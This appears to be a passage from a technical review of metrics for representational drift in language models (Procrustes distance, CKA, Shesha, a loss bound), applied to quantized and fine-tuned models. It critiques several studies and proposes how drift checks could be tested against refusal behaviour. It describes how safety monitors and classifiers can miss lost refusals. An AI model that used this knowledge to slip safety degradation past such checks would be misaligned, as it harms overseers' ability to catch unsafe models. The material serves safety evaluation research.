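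Without alignment, every activation has moved by 2 and K is 2, so the feature term is 4 and the head term is 0. The best alignment moves this difference to the head term. The feature term falls to 0, but the head term rises to 4 because the rotated head no longer matches the one the model uses.

The alignment that minimizes the feature term can increase the head term when the head itself has not rotated. Minimizing both together has no closed-form solution. Lin and Sun use no alignment by default, because the head term is then exactly zero for any variant whose head is unchanged. These variants include their adapters and most of the quantized versions outside the GGUF format, which compresses the head too.

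The aligned and unaligned similarities are equal only if XᵀY is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Mild quantization roughly preserves this property. Lin and Sun argue that harsher quantization breaks it, and that the resulting gap reflects "genuine asymmetric distortion that a rotation-invariant metric would mask". Their tables for individual models give only the unaligned similarity, so they don't show how large the gap is. Lin and Sun also compared how well the two similarities rank quantized models by change in loss. The mean rank correlation was 0.890 without alignment and 0.898 with it, so alignment makes little difference to this ranking.

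It may matter more for fine-tuning, where the evidence is mixed. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and medicine. They linked the loss of general abilities to distortion of the activations that no rotation can undo. The method with the best trade-off between learning and forgetting multiplies weight matrices by orthogonal matrices. On Qwen, it gained 11.6 points in mathematics and lost 2.6 in general ability, while low-rank adapters of similar size gained 7.2 and lost 7.8.

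In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Ni and colleagues argue that rotation itself makes fine-tuned models worse outside the training domain. They penalized changes to the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weights while training Llama and Qwen models on mathematics. For the same gain in mathematics, the models did better on other tasks than without the penalty. The two results are compatible because rotating directions inside one weight matrix need not rotate a whole layer's activations.

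### Ranking quantized models

Lin and Sun quantized seven models to between 2 and 8 bits with three families of methods. They ran each version on 512 items from each of five ordinary benchmarks, covering science questions, general knowledge, reading, trivia and school mathematics. They used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the reference answer from the tokens before it instead of writing its own answer. This takes one pass per item and gives both the activations and the loss.

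The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU.

| Version | Unaligned Ω | Feature term | Head term | Bound | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, 8-bit | 0.9988 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 23.2 | 0.0002 |
| Q4_K_M, 4-bit | 0.9764 | 79.3 | 17.4 | 96.8 | 0.036 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.9298 | 136.8 | 0 | 136.8 | 0.142 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 0.9124 | 155.5 | 0 | 155.5 | 0.075 |
| Q2_K, 2-bit | 0.7750 | 248.2 | 17.9 | 266.1 | 0.366 |

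For the 2-bit version, the typical length of an activation rises from 138.96 to 143.86. The scale term is the square of the difference, about 24. The shape term is 2 × 138.96 × 143.86 × 0.225, or about 9,000. The square root of their sum is about 95, and multiplying by K gives a feature term of 248.

The loss actually changed by 0.366, so the bound is more than 700 times too large. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would have a loss of only 11.8. The bound guarantees that the loss changes by less than 1 only if Ω is above 0.999996, but converting the model from one 16-bit number format to another gives an Ω of 0.9998.

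The bound is this loose because it assumes the worst case for every token, in which the activation moves straight along the line between the two most distant columns of the head and the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token throughout. Quantization errors scatter over thousands of directions. They also raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, so these changes cancel in the average.

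Lin and Sun therefore use the bound only to rank variants. For each combination of model and benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the bound and the size of the change in loss. Over ten combinations, five each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the mean was 0.875. That is a strong correlation, but simpler measures did as well:

| Measure | Mean rank correlation with change in loss |
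|---|---|
| CKA | 0.899 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.898 |
| Unaligned Ω | 0.890 |
| Full bound, no alignment | 0.875 |
| Full bound, best alignment | 0.906 |

None of the differences is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Lin and Sun's explanation is that these variants differ mainly in how much quantization distorted them, so any measure that grows with distortion ranks them in nearly the same order. A set that includes both 8-bit and 2-bit models is therefore an easy test for such measures.

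Separating scale from shape adds little here either. Across all the quantized versions, the shape term was typically about 7,700 times the scale term, partly because only the learned gains can affect the scale after the final RMSNorm. Including the head term made the unaligned ranking slightly worse. This term is nearly constant across bit widths in the GGUF files and zero for methods that do not change the head, so it mostly reflects the choice of method.

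The ranking also fails in some cases. On SQuAD, 2-bit quantization of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lowered Ω to 0.813 but changed the loss by only 0.014, while GPTQ quantization of the same model left Ω at 0.919 and changed the loss by 0.409. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, the correlation was −0.02, although the losses had barely changed, so there was little to rank.

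### Eight sequences are enough for a ranking

Lin and Sun argue that the bound is useful because it needs less data than the loss, even though the same forward pass produces both the loss and the activations. To test this, they calculated each score on a small sample for 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, then checked how well it predicted the versions' ranking by change in loss on all 512 sequences.

| Sequences | Change in loss on the sample | CKA | Bound, best alignment |
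|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.795 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| 32 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| 128 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.933 |

With eight sequences, the bound ranks the versions about as well as it ever does, while the loss is still noisy. The loss depends heavily on a few tokens that the model predicts poorly, whereas quantization distorts nearly every activation. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the bound was equally stable but less accurate, scoring 0.827 with both 8 and 512 sequences, while the loss scored 0.878 with only 32.

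This stability probably won't carry over to safety training, because eight ordinary prompts might contain none that the training affected.

Teacher forcing is also much faster than generating answers, taking 8.9 seconds instead of 557 on 256 mathematics problems. Lin and Sun checked whether it distorts the ranking by having each quantized Llama write its own continuations and then scoring both models on that text. The bound from reference answers predicted the order of the differences between their scores as well as the bound from the generated text did, with correlations of 0.958 and 0.947. Teacher forcing may be less reliable for refusals, since a different first word can lead to a completely different answer.

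### Fine-tuned models

For the fine-tuning experiments, Lin and Sun trained rank-32 adapters on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 300 and measured the change in loss on the same five ordinary benchmarks. They kept the output head frozen, so the bound consists only of the feature term.

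For Llama, the mean rank correlation was 0.831 over the ten combinations of training set and benchmark. But each correlation compares checkpoints from a single training run, in which both drift and forgetting usually grow with time, so ranking the checkpoints by step number would probably work well too. When the loss stopped changing early, as on SQuAD after BBQ training, the correlation fell to about 0.30.

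For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, 2-bit quantization and 300 steps of TruthfulQA training gave almost the same unaligned similarity (0.757 and 0.759), but fine-tuning changed the loss more than twice as much (2.58 versus 1.14). On SQuAD, fine-tuning distorted the activations less than 2-bit quantization did (similarities of 0.923 and 0.865) but changed the loss more than three times as much.

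| Llama-3.1-8B | 2-bit: Ω | 2-bit: change in loss | TruthfulQA adapter: Ω | TruthfulQA adapter: change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.757 | 1.14 | 0.759 | 2.58 |
| SQuAD | 0.865 | 0.40 | 0.923 | 1.34 |

Quantization spreads errors in all directions, but training lowers the loss by pushing activations in directions that change the output. A threshold for acceptable drift chosen on quantized models would therefore be too lenient for fine-tuned ones.

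The most extreme case is suspect. After BBQ training, Llama's similarity to the base model on school mathematics was 1.0000, yet its loss had changed by 0.061. The loss changed less after 3-bit quantization, even though similarity was only 0.963. The reported feature term after BBQ training is 0.69, nearly all of it from scale, while converting the base model between two 16-bit formats gives a feature term of 5.0 on the same benchmark. Three hundred steps of training are unlikely to disturb the activations less than rounding does, so a numerical error in Ω seems likelier than a real match.

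### Penalizing a change of shape

Because the unaligned Ω is differentiable, Lin and Sun could also use it during training. They added a penalty of λ(1 − Ω), calculated on 32 reference sequences, to discourage the adapters from changing the activations' shape. They compared the penalty with replay, which keeps training the model to predict those same sequences.

For Llama fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, the penalty reduced the average change in loss on the five benchmarks by 19%, from 0.843 to 0.681, while replay reduced it by 9%, to 0.764. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave similar results. The penalized model also learned TruthfulQA better than the unpenalized one.

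Training adapters on only the top 16 layers reduced the average change much further, to 0.404, compared with 0.680 for the penalty and 0.815 for ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned TruthfulQA better than the ordinary fine-tuned model did. Lin and Sun discount the result because the model learned TruthfulQA less well than the penalized one.

The penalty did not help in the other experiments. With Llama and BBQ, it restored more of the activations' shape, raising the average similarity from 0.93 to 0.98, but it also increased the average change in loss from 0.179 to 0.195. On MMLU, the change in loss rose from 0.353 to 0.500. With Qwen, the activations had barely changed shape in the first place, and neither the penalty nor replay made a clear difference.

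These averages also count any change in loss as forgetting, even a decrease. The bound has the same limitation because it concerns only the size of the change.

### What a test on refusals would need

TruthfulQA covers honesty and BBQ covers bias, but training on them does not teach a model to refuse. Lin and Sun also measured loss on ordinary benchmarks, which is a poor guide to refusal. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports that quantized Llama, Qwen and Mistral models can keep a low perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) while becoming significantly less safe. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct made attacks on it succeed more often, especially when both weights and activations were reduced to 4 bits.

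In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured refusal separately from the quality of ordinary answers in 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, quality did not fall, or fell only slightly, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Someone who correctly ranked these models by loss on ordinary text could still approve the most dangerous ones.

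A test of the PRISM measures for safety would therefore need different prompts, with separate results for harmful requests and for harmless ones that look similar. The harmless ones matter because quantization sometimes strengthens refusal instead of weakening it, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes from earlier work.

It would also need a different target. The bound works with any text that both models can score, so an evaluator could pair each harmful request with a written refusal and measure how much the loss on that refusal changes. But that loss also rises when a model still refuses but uses different wording. Kadadekar found that the versions that lost the most refusals also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so the loss on a fixed refusal would not separate fewer refusals from more varied wording.

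A better target is the balance between refusing and complying. At the first token of the answer, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" is

x · (h_Sorry − h_Sure)

where x is the activation entering the head. If the head is frozen, this is a fixed readout, and subtracting its value in the base model from its value in the tuned model gives the exact change, including its sign. There is no need for a bound that is hundreds of times too large. The evaluator would still have to let the models write full answers and judge them, because a model can refuse without saying "Sorry" or start with it and then comply. Simple phrase matching isn't enough for this step. In Kadadekar's data, it differed from a judge model's refusal rate by as much as 65 points.

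The set of models should include several safety-tuned versions of one base model and versions that drifted by a similar amount under ordinary fine-tuning. If Procrustes distance cannot separate the two groups, it measures how much training happened rather than what the training did. Safety tuning that updates every weight would change the output head as well as the activations, a case that Lin and Sun leave to future work.

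## Twenty-three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

Lin and Sun's quantized models were easy to rank because they differed mainly in how much quantization had damaged them. Released chat models are a harder test, because their developers tuned them on different data for different purposes. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) measured drift in 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models using Procrustes distance, CKA and Shesha, a measure Raju devised. Raju recommends Shesha for monitoring and warns that Procrustes distance raises too many false alarms. That warning seems to be due mostly to the scale on which Raju reported the distance.

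### Models and prompts

The models come from 11 families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Falcon, and have between 0.14 and 7 billion parameters. Raju ran four sets of 50 prompts, written by language models, through both models in each pair. The prompts were statements of fact ("The Earth orbits around the Sun."), descriptions of scenes, requests for explanations and small talk. Raju did not include a set of harmful requests.

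For each prompt, Raju averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens and scaled the average to length 1. Averaging gives no special weight to the last token, where a chat model is about to start its answer. Scaling hides any change in the length of a prompt's vector, as the four-point example showed.

The study's abstract describes the drift as a result of "post-training alignment", but the study compares base models with instruction-tuned ones, and instruction tuning includes much besides safety training. Safety examples can be a tiny share of the training data, as in the Olmo 3 mix, and Raju's design does not separate their effect from that of the other examples.

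Raju mistakenly lists Pythia-1B-deduped as the tuned version of Pythia-1B. It is a second model, pretrained separately on the same text with duplicates removed. The pair is still a useful control. It has the smallest drift of all 23 by CKA and by Procrustes, and the second smallest by Shesha, so by these measures, the two separately pretrained models are more alike than almost any tuned model and its base.

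Part of the reason may be that the paired models did not always read the same text. Raju wrapped each prompt in the model's chat template if its tokenizer had one. Many base models have no template, so in some pairs the tuned model probably read a wrapped prompt and the base model a bare one. The tuned model's average over tokens then includes the template. "The Earth orbits around the Sun." is about seven tokens long, so even a short template could make up half of the tokens averaged. The Pythia models are not chat models and presumably both read bare prompts. Mismatched inputs may make the figures below overstate the effect of tuning, and Raju does not say which pairs had them.

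### The three measures

Raju's Shesha drift compares the cosine distances between prompts in the base model with those in the tuned model. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations, and fifty prompts give 1,225 distances per model. Raju ranks each model's distances by size, calculates the correlation between the two rankings and subtracts it from 1. The drift is zero if tuning left the distances in the same order, even if their sizes changed.

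CKA drift is 1 minus CKA, corrected for small-sample bias. Raju defines Procrustes drift as 1 minus "Procrustes similarity after optimal orthogonal alignment" but gives no formula for the similarity.

The table shows some of the pairs in order of size, with drift averaged over the four sets of prompts.

| Pair | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, Instruct | 10.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
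| BLOOM-560M, BLOOMZ | 35.5% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Pythia-1B, deduplicated | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Instruct | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, Chat | 18.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, Instruct | 13.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Instruct | 33.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 18.5% | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| Falcon-7B, Instruct | 34.1% | 25.8% | 26.8% |

Across the 23 pairs, mean drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The gap was widest for the two Llama pairs, at 34.0% against 6.5%, a ratio of 5.23. For BLOOM the ratio was 1.14. Raju concludes that Shesha is about twice as sensitive as CKA, and that instruction tuning reorganized the Llama models in ways that existing tools do not detect.

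But the two percentages are on different scales. Shesha drift runs from 0 to 2, according to the PyPI page for Raju's *Shesha* software, where 1 means the distances are unrelated and 2 means their order is completely reversed. Suppose the cosine distances between three prompts are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in the base model, and tuning changes them to 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. Shesha drift is 200% because the order has reversed, while ordinary CKA on the same activations is 0.978, a drift of 2.2%. A much larger Shesha drift therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an important change. Raju did not measure behaviour in the 23 pairs, so there is no way to tell whether 34.0% or 6.5% better describes what happened to Llama.

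The ratio also varied with the prompts, from 1.44 on requests for explanations to 2.37 on statements of fact. Raju suggests that instruction tuning organizes the representation around instructions and disturbs it more broadly on other text. That is possible, but the ratio alone doesn't show which kind of prompt had the larger change in representation, because it would also fall if CKA drift rose.

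### Rotation does not explain the gap

Raju attributes Shesha's sensitivity partly to its response to rotations, which CKA and Procrustes distance ignore. Raju argues that Shesha can therefore detect a reorganization that the other two miss. This is true of one measure called Shesha, but Raju used a different measure with the same name for the 23 pairs.

The original version, which *Geometric Stability* also defines, measures how consistent a single model is with itself. It splits the model's dimensions at random into two halves, computes a table of cosine distances from each half and correlates the two tables. Raju averages the result over 30 splits. A rotation mixes the dimensions of one half with those of the other, so it can change this score.

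The drift measure compares the full table from the base model with the full table from the tuned model, without splitting either one. A rotation preserves the angle between any two prompts, so if Y is a rotated copy of X, every cosine distance stays the same and Shesha drift is zero, as are Procrustes distance and CKA drift. All three would miss the flipped refusal axis from the earlier example. The split-half version would miss it too, because reversing the sign of one dimension changes no inner product within either half.

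For activations of length 1, cosine distance is 1 minus the inner product, so Shesha and CKA start from the same table of inner products. CKA centres the table and gives large entries the most weight. Shesha keeps only the order of the distances, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking has the same effect whether their distances are nearly equal or far apart.

Raju's other explanation, that CKA responds mostly to the largest principal components, fits this better. If tuning left a few dominant directions unchanged but rearranged the small differences between prompts, CKA would hardly change, as the deletion examples showed, while Shesha could change a lot. This doesn't establish whether those small differences affect what the Llama models do.

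Procrustes alignment removes rotations, so Raju's appendix cannot be right in suggesting that Procrustes distance may react to quantization because of "rigid geometric rotations".

### The Procrustes column seems to mix two scales

In Raju's table, Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in each of the 11 smallest pairs and higher in each of the 12 largest. The two Llama pairs barely differ from each other in Shesha or CKA drift, but Procrustes drift is 4.2% for the smaller and 13.8% for the larger. TinyLlama and Qwen2-1.5B are similar in size and CKA drift, but one has seven times the Procrustes drift of the other.

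A change of formula would explain most of this. The smaller models' figures may be 1 − NBS, where NBS is normalized Bures similarity, and the larger models' figures may be P/2, where P is the normalized Procrustes distance. Since P² = 2(1 − NBS), a figure of p on the second scale equals 2p² on the first. The larger Llama's 13.8% would then become 3.8%, close to the smaller one's 4.2%. After the same conversion, 11 of the 12 larger pairs (all but Qwen2-1.5B) have a Procrustes drift between 0.56 and 0.80 times their CKA drift, compared with 0.59 to 0.78 for the smaller pairs.

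This is an inference from the numbers, and Shesha's published source code can't confirm it. Its Procrustes function scales both matrices to unit size, then averages the squared differences over all entries. For 50 prompts and 1,000 dimensions, that average cannot exceed 0.00004, so the function could not return a drift of several percent. Raju must have used other code for the study.

*Geometric Stability* reports most of the same drift results and gives a mean Procrustes drift of 15.0%, which is 1.17 times the CKA mean. If the column mixes two scales, that mean has no clear interpretation. If every pair were on the 1 − NBS scale, Procrustes would show less drift than CKA in all but one pair.

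### Noise, quantization and random adapters

The warning about false alarms comes from other experiments, in which Raju damaged models artificially. These involve no instruction tuning or safety training.

In the first experiment, Raju added Gaussian noise at 51 levels to 26 sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into a single vector. At each level, Raju measured the drift with Shesha, CKA and Procrustes, and fitted a new classifier to judge from the vectors whether film reviews were positive. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935 respectively. In 15 language models with added noise, quantized weights or random low-rank adapters, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903.

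These correlations are high partly because the test is easy, as it was with Lin and Sun's quantized models. The noise level alone would probably have predicted the loss about as accurately.

Raju then compared how early the measures detect drift, counting drift as detected once it passed 5%. Shesha passed this threshold before CKA in 19 of the 26 encoders and tied with it in the other seven. On average, Procrustes passed it at a noise level of 0.040, Shesha at 0.123 and CKA at 0.136.

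That early warning came with more false alarms. Raju counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. In such cases, Procrustes raised an alarm 44% of the time, and Shesha and CKA 7.3% of the time, according to the text. The caption of the figure for this result gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, based on 124 observations with random adapters. Both pairs of percentages would follow from 48 alarms for Procrustes and 8 for Shesha, divided by 109 cases in the text and 124 in the caption, but Raju does not give the counts.

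### A shared 5% threshold

Raju attributes the false alarms to small disturbances that add up across thousands of minor directions, which Procrustes distance counts and CKA mostly ignores. This explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from the effect of scale seen in the deletion examples. Procrustes distance grows in proportion to the disturbance, while 1 − CKA and, in these data, Shesha drift grow roughly with its square.

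The appendix gives averages for the sentence encoders at each noise level. It lists the accuracy figures under a sentence-similarity task, whereas the main text describes a film-review task. The last column below is the square of the Procrustes figure.

| Noise | Accuracy loss | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes | Procrustes, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
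| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Doubling the noise from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles Procrustes drift and roughly quadruples Shesha drift. Squaring the Procrustes distance keeps the models in the same order of drift, but makes it the least sensitive of the three measures instead of the most sensitive. The squared distance passes 5% only when the noise is close to 0.15, a higher level than for Shesha or CKA. Squaring would not have removed the false alarms so easily if noise in minor directions were their main cause.

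The same applies to the 37-fold inflation that Raju stresses, which compares a Procrustes drift of 1.50% with a Shesha drift of 0.04% for the weakest random adapters. The square of 1.50% is 0.02%, less than Shesha's figure. Procrustes drift is a distance and Shesha drift is a squared quantity, so their ratio grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, and a still weaker adapter would have given an even larger ratio.

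Raju also compared the measures with an ROC analysis, which does not depend on their scales. It tries every threshold and compares the share of damaged models that a measure detects with the share of undamaged models it wrongly flags. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. On the models with random adapters, the area was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. So with a threshold suited to it, Procrustes separates damaged from undamaged models about as well as the other two measures.

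Raju still sees an advantage for Shesha. With each threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, Shesha caught 90.2% of the degradations and Procrustes caught 85.4%. Raju gives no figure for CKA and no margin of error. These percentages could come from as few as 41 cases, with Shesha catching 37 and Procrustes 35, and a difference of two cases would be weak support for a recommendation.

An evaluator who uses Procrustes distance as an alarm should therefore set its threshold from data. One way is to measure the distance for a set of changes known to be harmless and choose the value that only 5% of those distances exceed. The threshold will depend on the model, the layer and the prompts. It will also depend on the number of prompts, because Raju corrected CKA for small samples but apparently not Procrustes, and 50 prompts is far fewer than the number of dimensions.

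### What counts as a false alarm for safety

All these rates depend on Raju's definition of a harmless change as one that leaves a classifier of ordinary text about as accurate as before. A model can pass such a test and still lose many of its refusals, as Kadadekar's quantized models showed. Under Raju's definition, an alarm over such a model would count as a false alarm.

Raju also retrained the classifier for the sentence encoders at every noise level, so this readout can adapt to changes that would break a fixed one.

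Fixed readouts can fail after very little drift. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested safety classifiers that developers train once on a model's embeddings and keep using as the model changes. Disturbing the embeddings by about 1 degree lowered the classifiers' area under the ROC curve from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell by only 14%, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence.

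For embeddings of length 1, a change of 1 degree is a raw distance of about 0.02, which is below a 5% threshold even for Procrustes, unless centring removes most of the embeddings' length. The disturbance was artificial and the classifiers were separate from the model, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a model's own refusals break. It does show that a safety system can fail while a measure stays below its threshold.

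Raju's advice allows for this to some extent. Raju would still use Procrustes distance where operators can tolerate false alarms, such as in a security-critical system where they would want to investigate any change. Checking a safety-tuned model after an update is arguably such a case. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of refusal tests, while a missed change could mean releasing a model that helps with dangerous requests. But nobody can work out the right balance from these experiments, because Raju did not count refusals in any of them.

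The other half of Raju's study suggests a measure targeted at the particular distinction being studied. It concerns steering, which here means adding a vector to a sentence encoder's output to change a classifier's prediction. Across 35 encoders, Raju tried to predict how strongly steering would affect the classification of film reviews. The split-half version of Shesha, which measures a representation's general consistency without using labels, had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect. A version that compares the distances with the reviews' labels reached 0.96.

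Raju also uses labels to define a simpler score, the share of total variance that lies between classes. If the classes are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this is the share p from the earlier bound on individual targets, apart from Raju's scaling of the activations. An evaluator could compute the score for the base and tuned models, and a sharp fall would be a reason to test refusals even if the overall distance were small. The score would still miss the flipped refusal axis, because swapping the two classes' positions leaves the variance between them unchanged.

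## Which layers and which prompts to compare

Raju compared every pair of models at the final layer, on 50 prompts at a time. A different layer or a larger set of prompts could have changed the figures considerably.

### Change grows toward the output

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned to predict the next word or a hidden word, to judge whether one sentence follows another, or to give two noisy encodings of the same sentence similar vectors (the contrastive objectives SimCSE and Barlow Twins). All the training text came from Wikipedia, and none of the experiments involved safety training or instruction tuning.

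Billa recorded a model's activations on 290 short texts about mathematics and relations, before and after training, and averaged them over each text's tokens. The recordings came from seven depths, from 10% of the way through the layers to the last layer. Billa computed the normalized Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA at each depth, then fitted a line to each measure's seven values. A positive slope means activations changed more near the output.

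Both slopes were positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, and in the remaining one they were almost flat. The design favoured this result in 76 of the runs, because Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in 38 and the lower layers had smaller learning rates in another 38. The other 114 runs had neither feature, and both slopes were still positive in 113 of them.

Some of the rise comes from how the residual stream works. A layer's activations include everything that earlier blocks added, so if training changed only block 5 of 32, the distance would be zero before block 5 and usually above zero at every layer after it.

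Models differ in how much of the change is concentrated at the last layer. By CKA, the last of the seven depths accounts for essentially all the change in OPT-125M but only 47% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Billa attributes this difference to the architecture of the two models' blocks. Normalization may also contribute. For many models, software returns the last layer's activations after the final normalization but the earlier layers' activations without it, so a few extreme dimensions could dominate CKA at every depth except the last.

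### Equal updates at every layer

Later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger weight updates, which might fully explain why they change more. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every optimizer step, keeping its direction, so that the layer's weights moved by one thousandth of their own size.

The table gives Procrustes slopes for two of the objectives. The feed-forward part of a sequential block takes the attention part's output as its input, while both parts of a parallel block take the same input.

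| Model | Blocks | Word prediction: standard | Word prediction: equal updates | SimCSE: standard | SimCSE: equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

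Across all four objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks. With parallel blocks, it clearly stayed positive in only 2 of 8 cases, both with CodeGen on word-prediction tasks.

A collapsed slope doesn't prove that update size was the only cause. Billa suspects that contrastive objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers of models that process text left to right. Scaling up those tiny updates would add noise to the early layers, and that added change would flatten the slope.

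The difference between block types did not hold in larger models either. With equal updates on next-word prediction, the slope rose from zero in the small Pythia to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, and fell from 0.296 in the small OPT to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B.

So a peak in a depth profile is weak evidence of which layers produce a behaviour, because the peak may reflect the optimizer, how the layers are connected, or changes inherited from earlier layers. Billa also put low-rank adapters only in the layers that had changed most. For hidden-word prediction in BERT-base, this gave a loss of 2.440, worse than the 2.305 from randomly chosen layers. In Mamba, which is not a transformer, the most-changed layers did better than random ones in five of six comparisons.

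An evaluator who wants to know where refusal changed could copy the tuned weights into the base model one block at a time and count refusals. Comparing distances at the same layer across several tuned models is safer than comparing distances at different layers within one model.

### Inside attention and feed-forward blocks

Huang and colleagues studied 20 of the Qwen and Llama models they had tuned on mathematics or medicine. They ran general test questions through the models and recorded the attention queries, keys and values and the feed-forward output at layers 9 and 18. Their Procrustes residual is the distance left after centring and alignment, divided by the size of the base model's activations, so it also reflects changes in overall scale.

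The residual had a correlation of 0.71 and a rank correlation of 0.57 with forgetting (the average drop on three tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning). CKA did slightly better, with a correlation of −0.76 and a rank correlation of −0.71. Its correlations are negative because high CKA means little change.

These correlations use 160 points, but each model accounts for eight of them, all with the same forgetting score. One method is also far from the rest, as the averages for the feed-forward output at layer 18 show.

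| Training method | Procrustes residual | CKA | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| Every weight | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

PiSSA, which initializes its adapters from the strongest directions of the pretrained weights, damaged the models badly, and the damage shows up in every measure. Of the other two methods, training every weight and training ordinary adapters, the one with the larger residual had slightly less forgetting.

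For PiSSA, all four residuals were larger at layer 9 than at layer 18, whereas for the other methods all four were larger at layer 18. An evaluator who checked only late layers would have underestimated the change in the most damaged models.

The choice of measure affects which part of a block seems to have changed most. When Huang and colleagues trained every weight, the keys at layer 18 changed more than the feed-forward output by Procrustes residual (0.201 versus 0.164) but less by CKA (0.966 versus 0.865, where a higher value means greater similarity).

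Ignoring rotations is also harder to justify for queries and keys than for the residual stream. Attention scores are inner products of queries and keys, so rotating only the queries would change which tokens the model attends to, but the Procrustes residual for the queries would still be zero. None of the three tests measures refusal, so the correlations are with loss of abilities rather than loss of safety.

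### Too few prompts

Even at the right layer, a comparison can fail when there are far fewer prompts than dimensions. Suppose X and Y each represent N prompts in d dimensions, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. X and Y are unrelated, so a good measure should find no similarity between them.

Each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix K_X is the squared length of one activation, which is about d, the number of dimensions. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated activations, typically around √d in size. When d is 4,096, the diagonal entries are about 4,096 and the off-diagonal entries are about 64. Both kernel matrices are therefore close to 4,096 times the identity matrix, and so close to each other. The activations in each cloud are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a rotation can closely align any two such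 clouds.

For CKA, Tr(K_X K_Y) is about Nd², because only the diagonals line up, while Tr(K_X²) is about Nd² + N²d. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + N/d)

For normalized Bures similarity (NBS), write K_X = d(I + A) and K_Y = d(I + B), where A and B are small. Expanding the fidelity gives 1 − NBS ≈ ‖A − B‖²/(8N). The N² entries of A − B have an average square of about 2/d, so

NBS ≈ 1 − N/(4d)

With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated clouds get these scores:

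| Prompts | CKA | NBS | Normalized Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.953 | 0.988 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.35 |

The true distance is √2, or about 1.41. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions in which CKA was 0.976, as the CKA formula predicts. A corrected CKA, which leaves out the diagonals of the kernel matrices, was 0.001.

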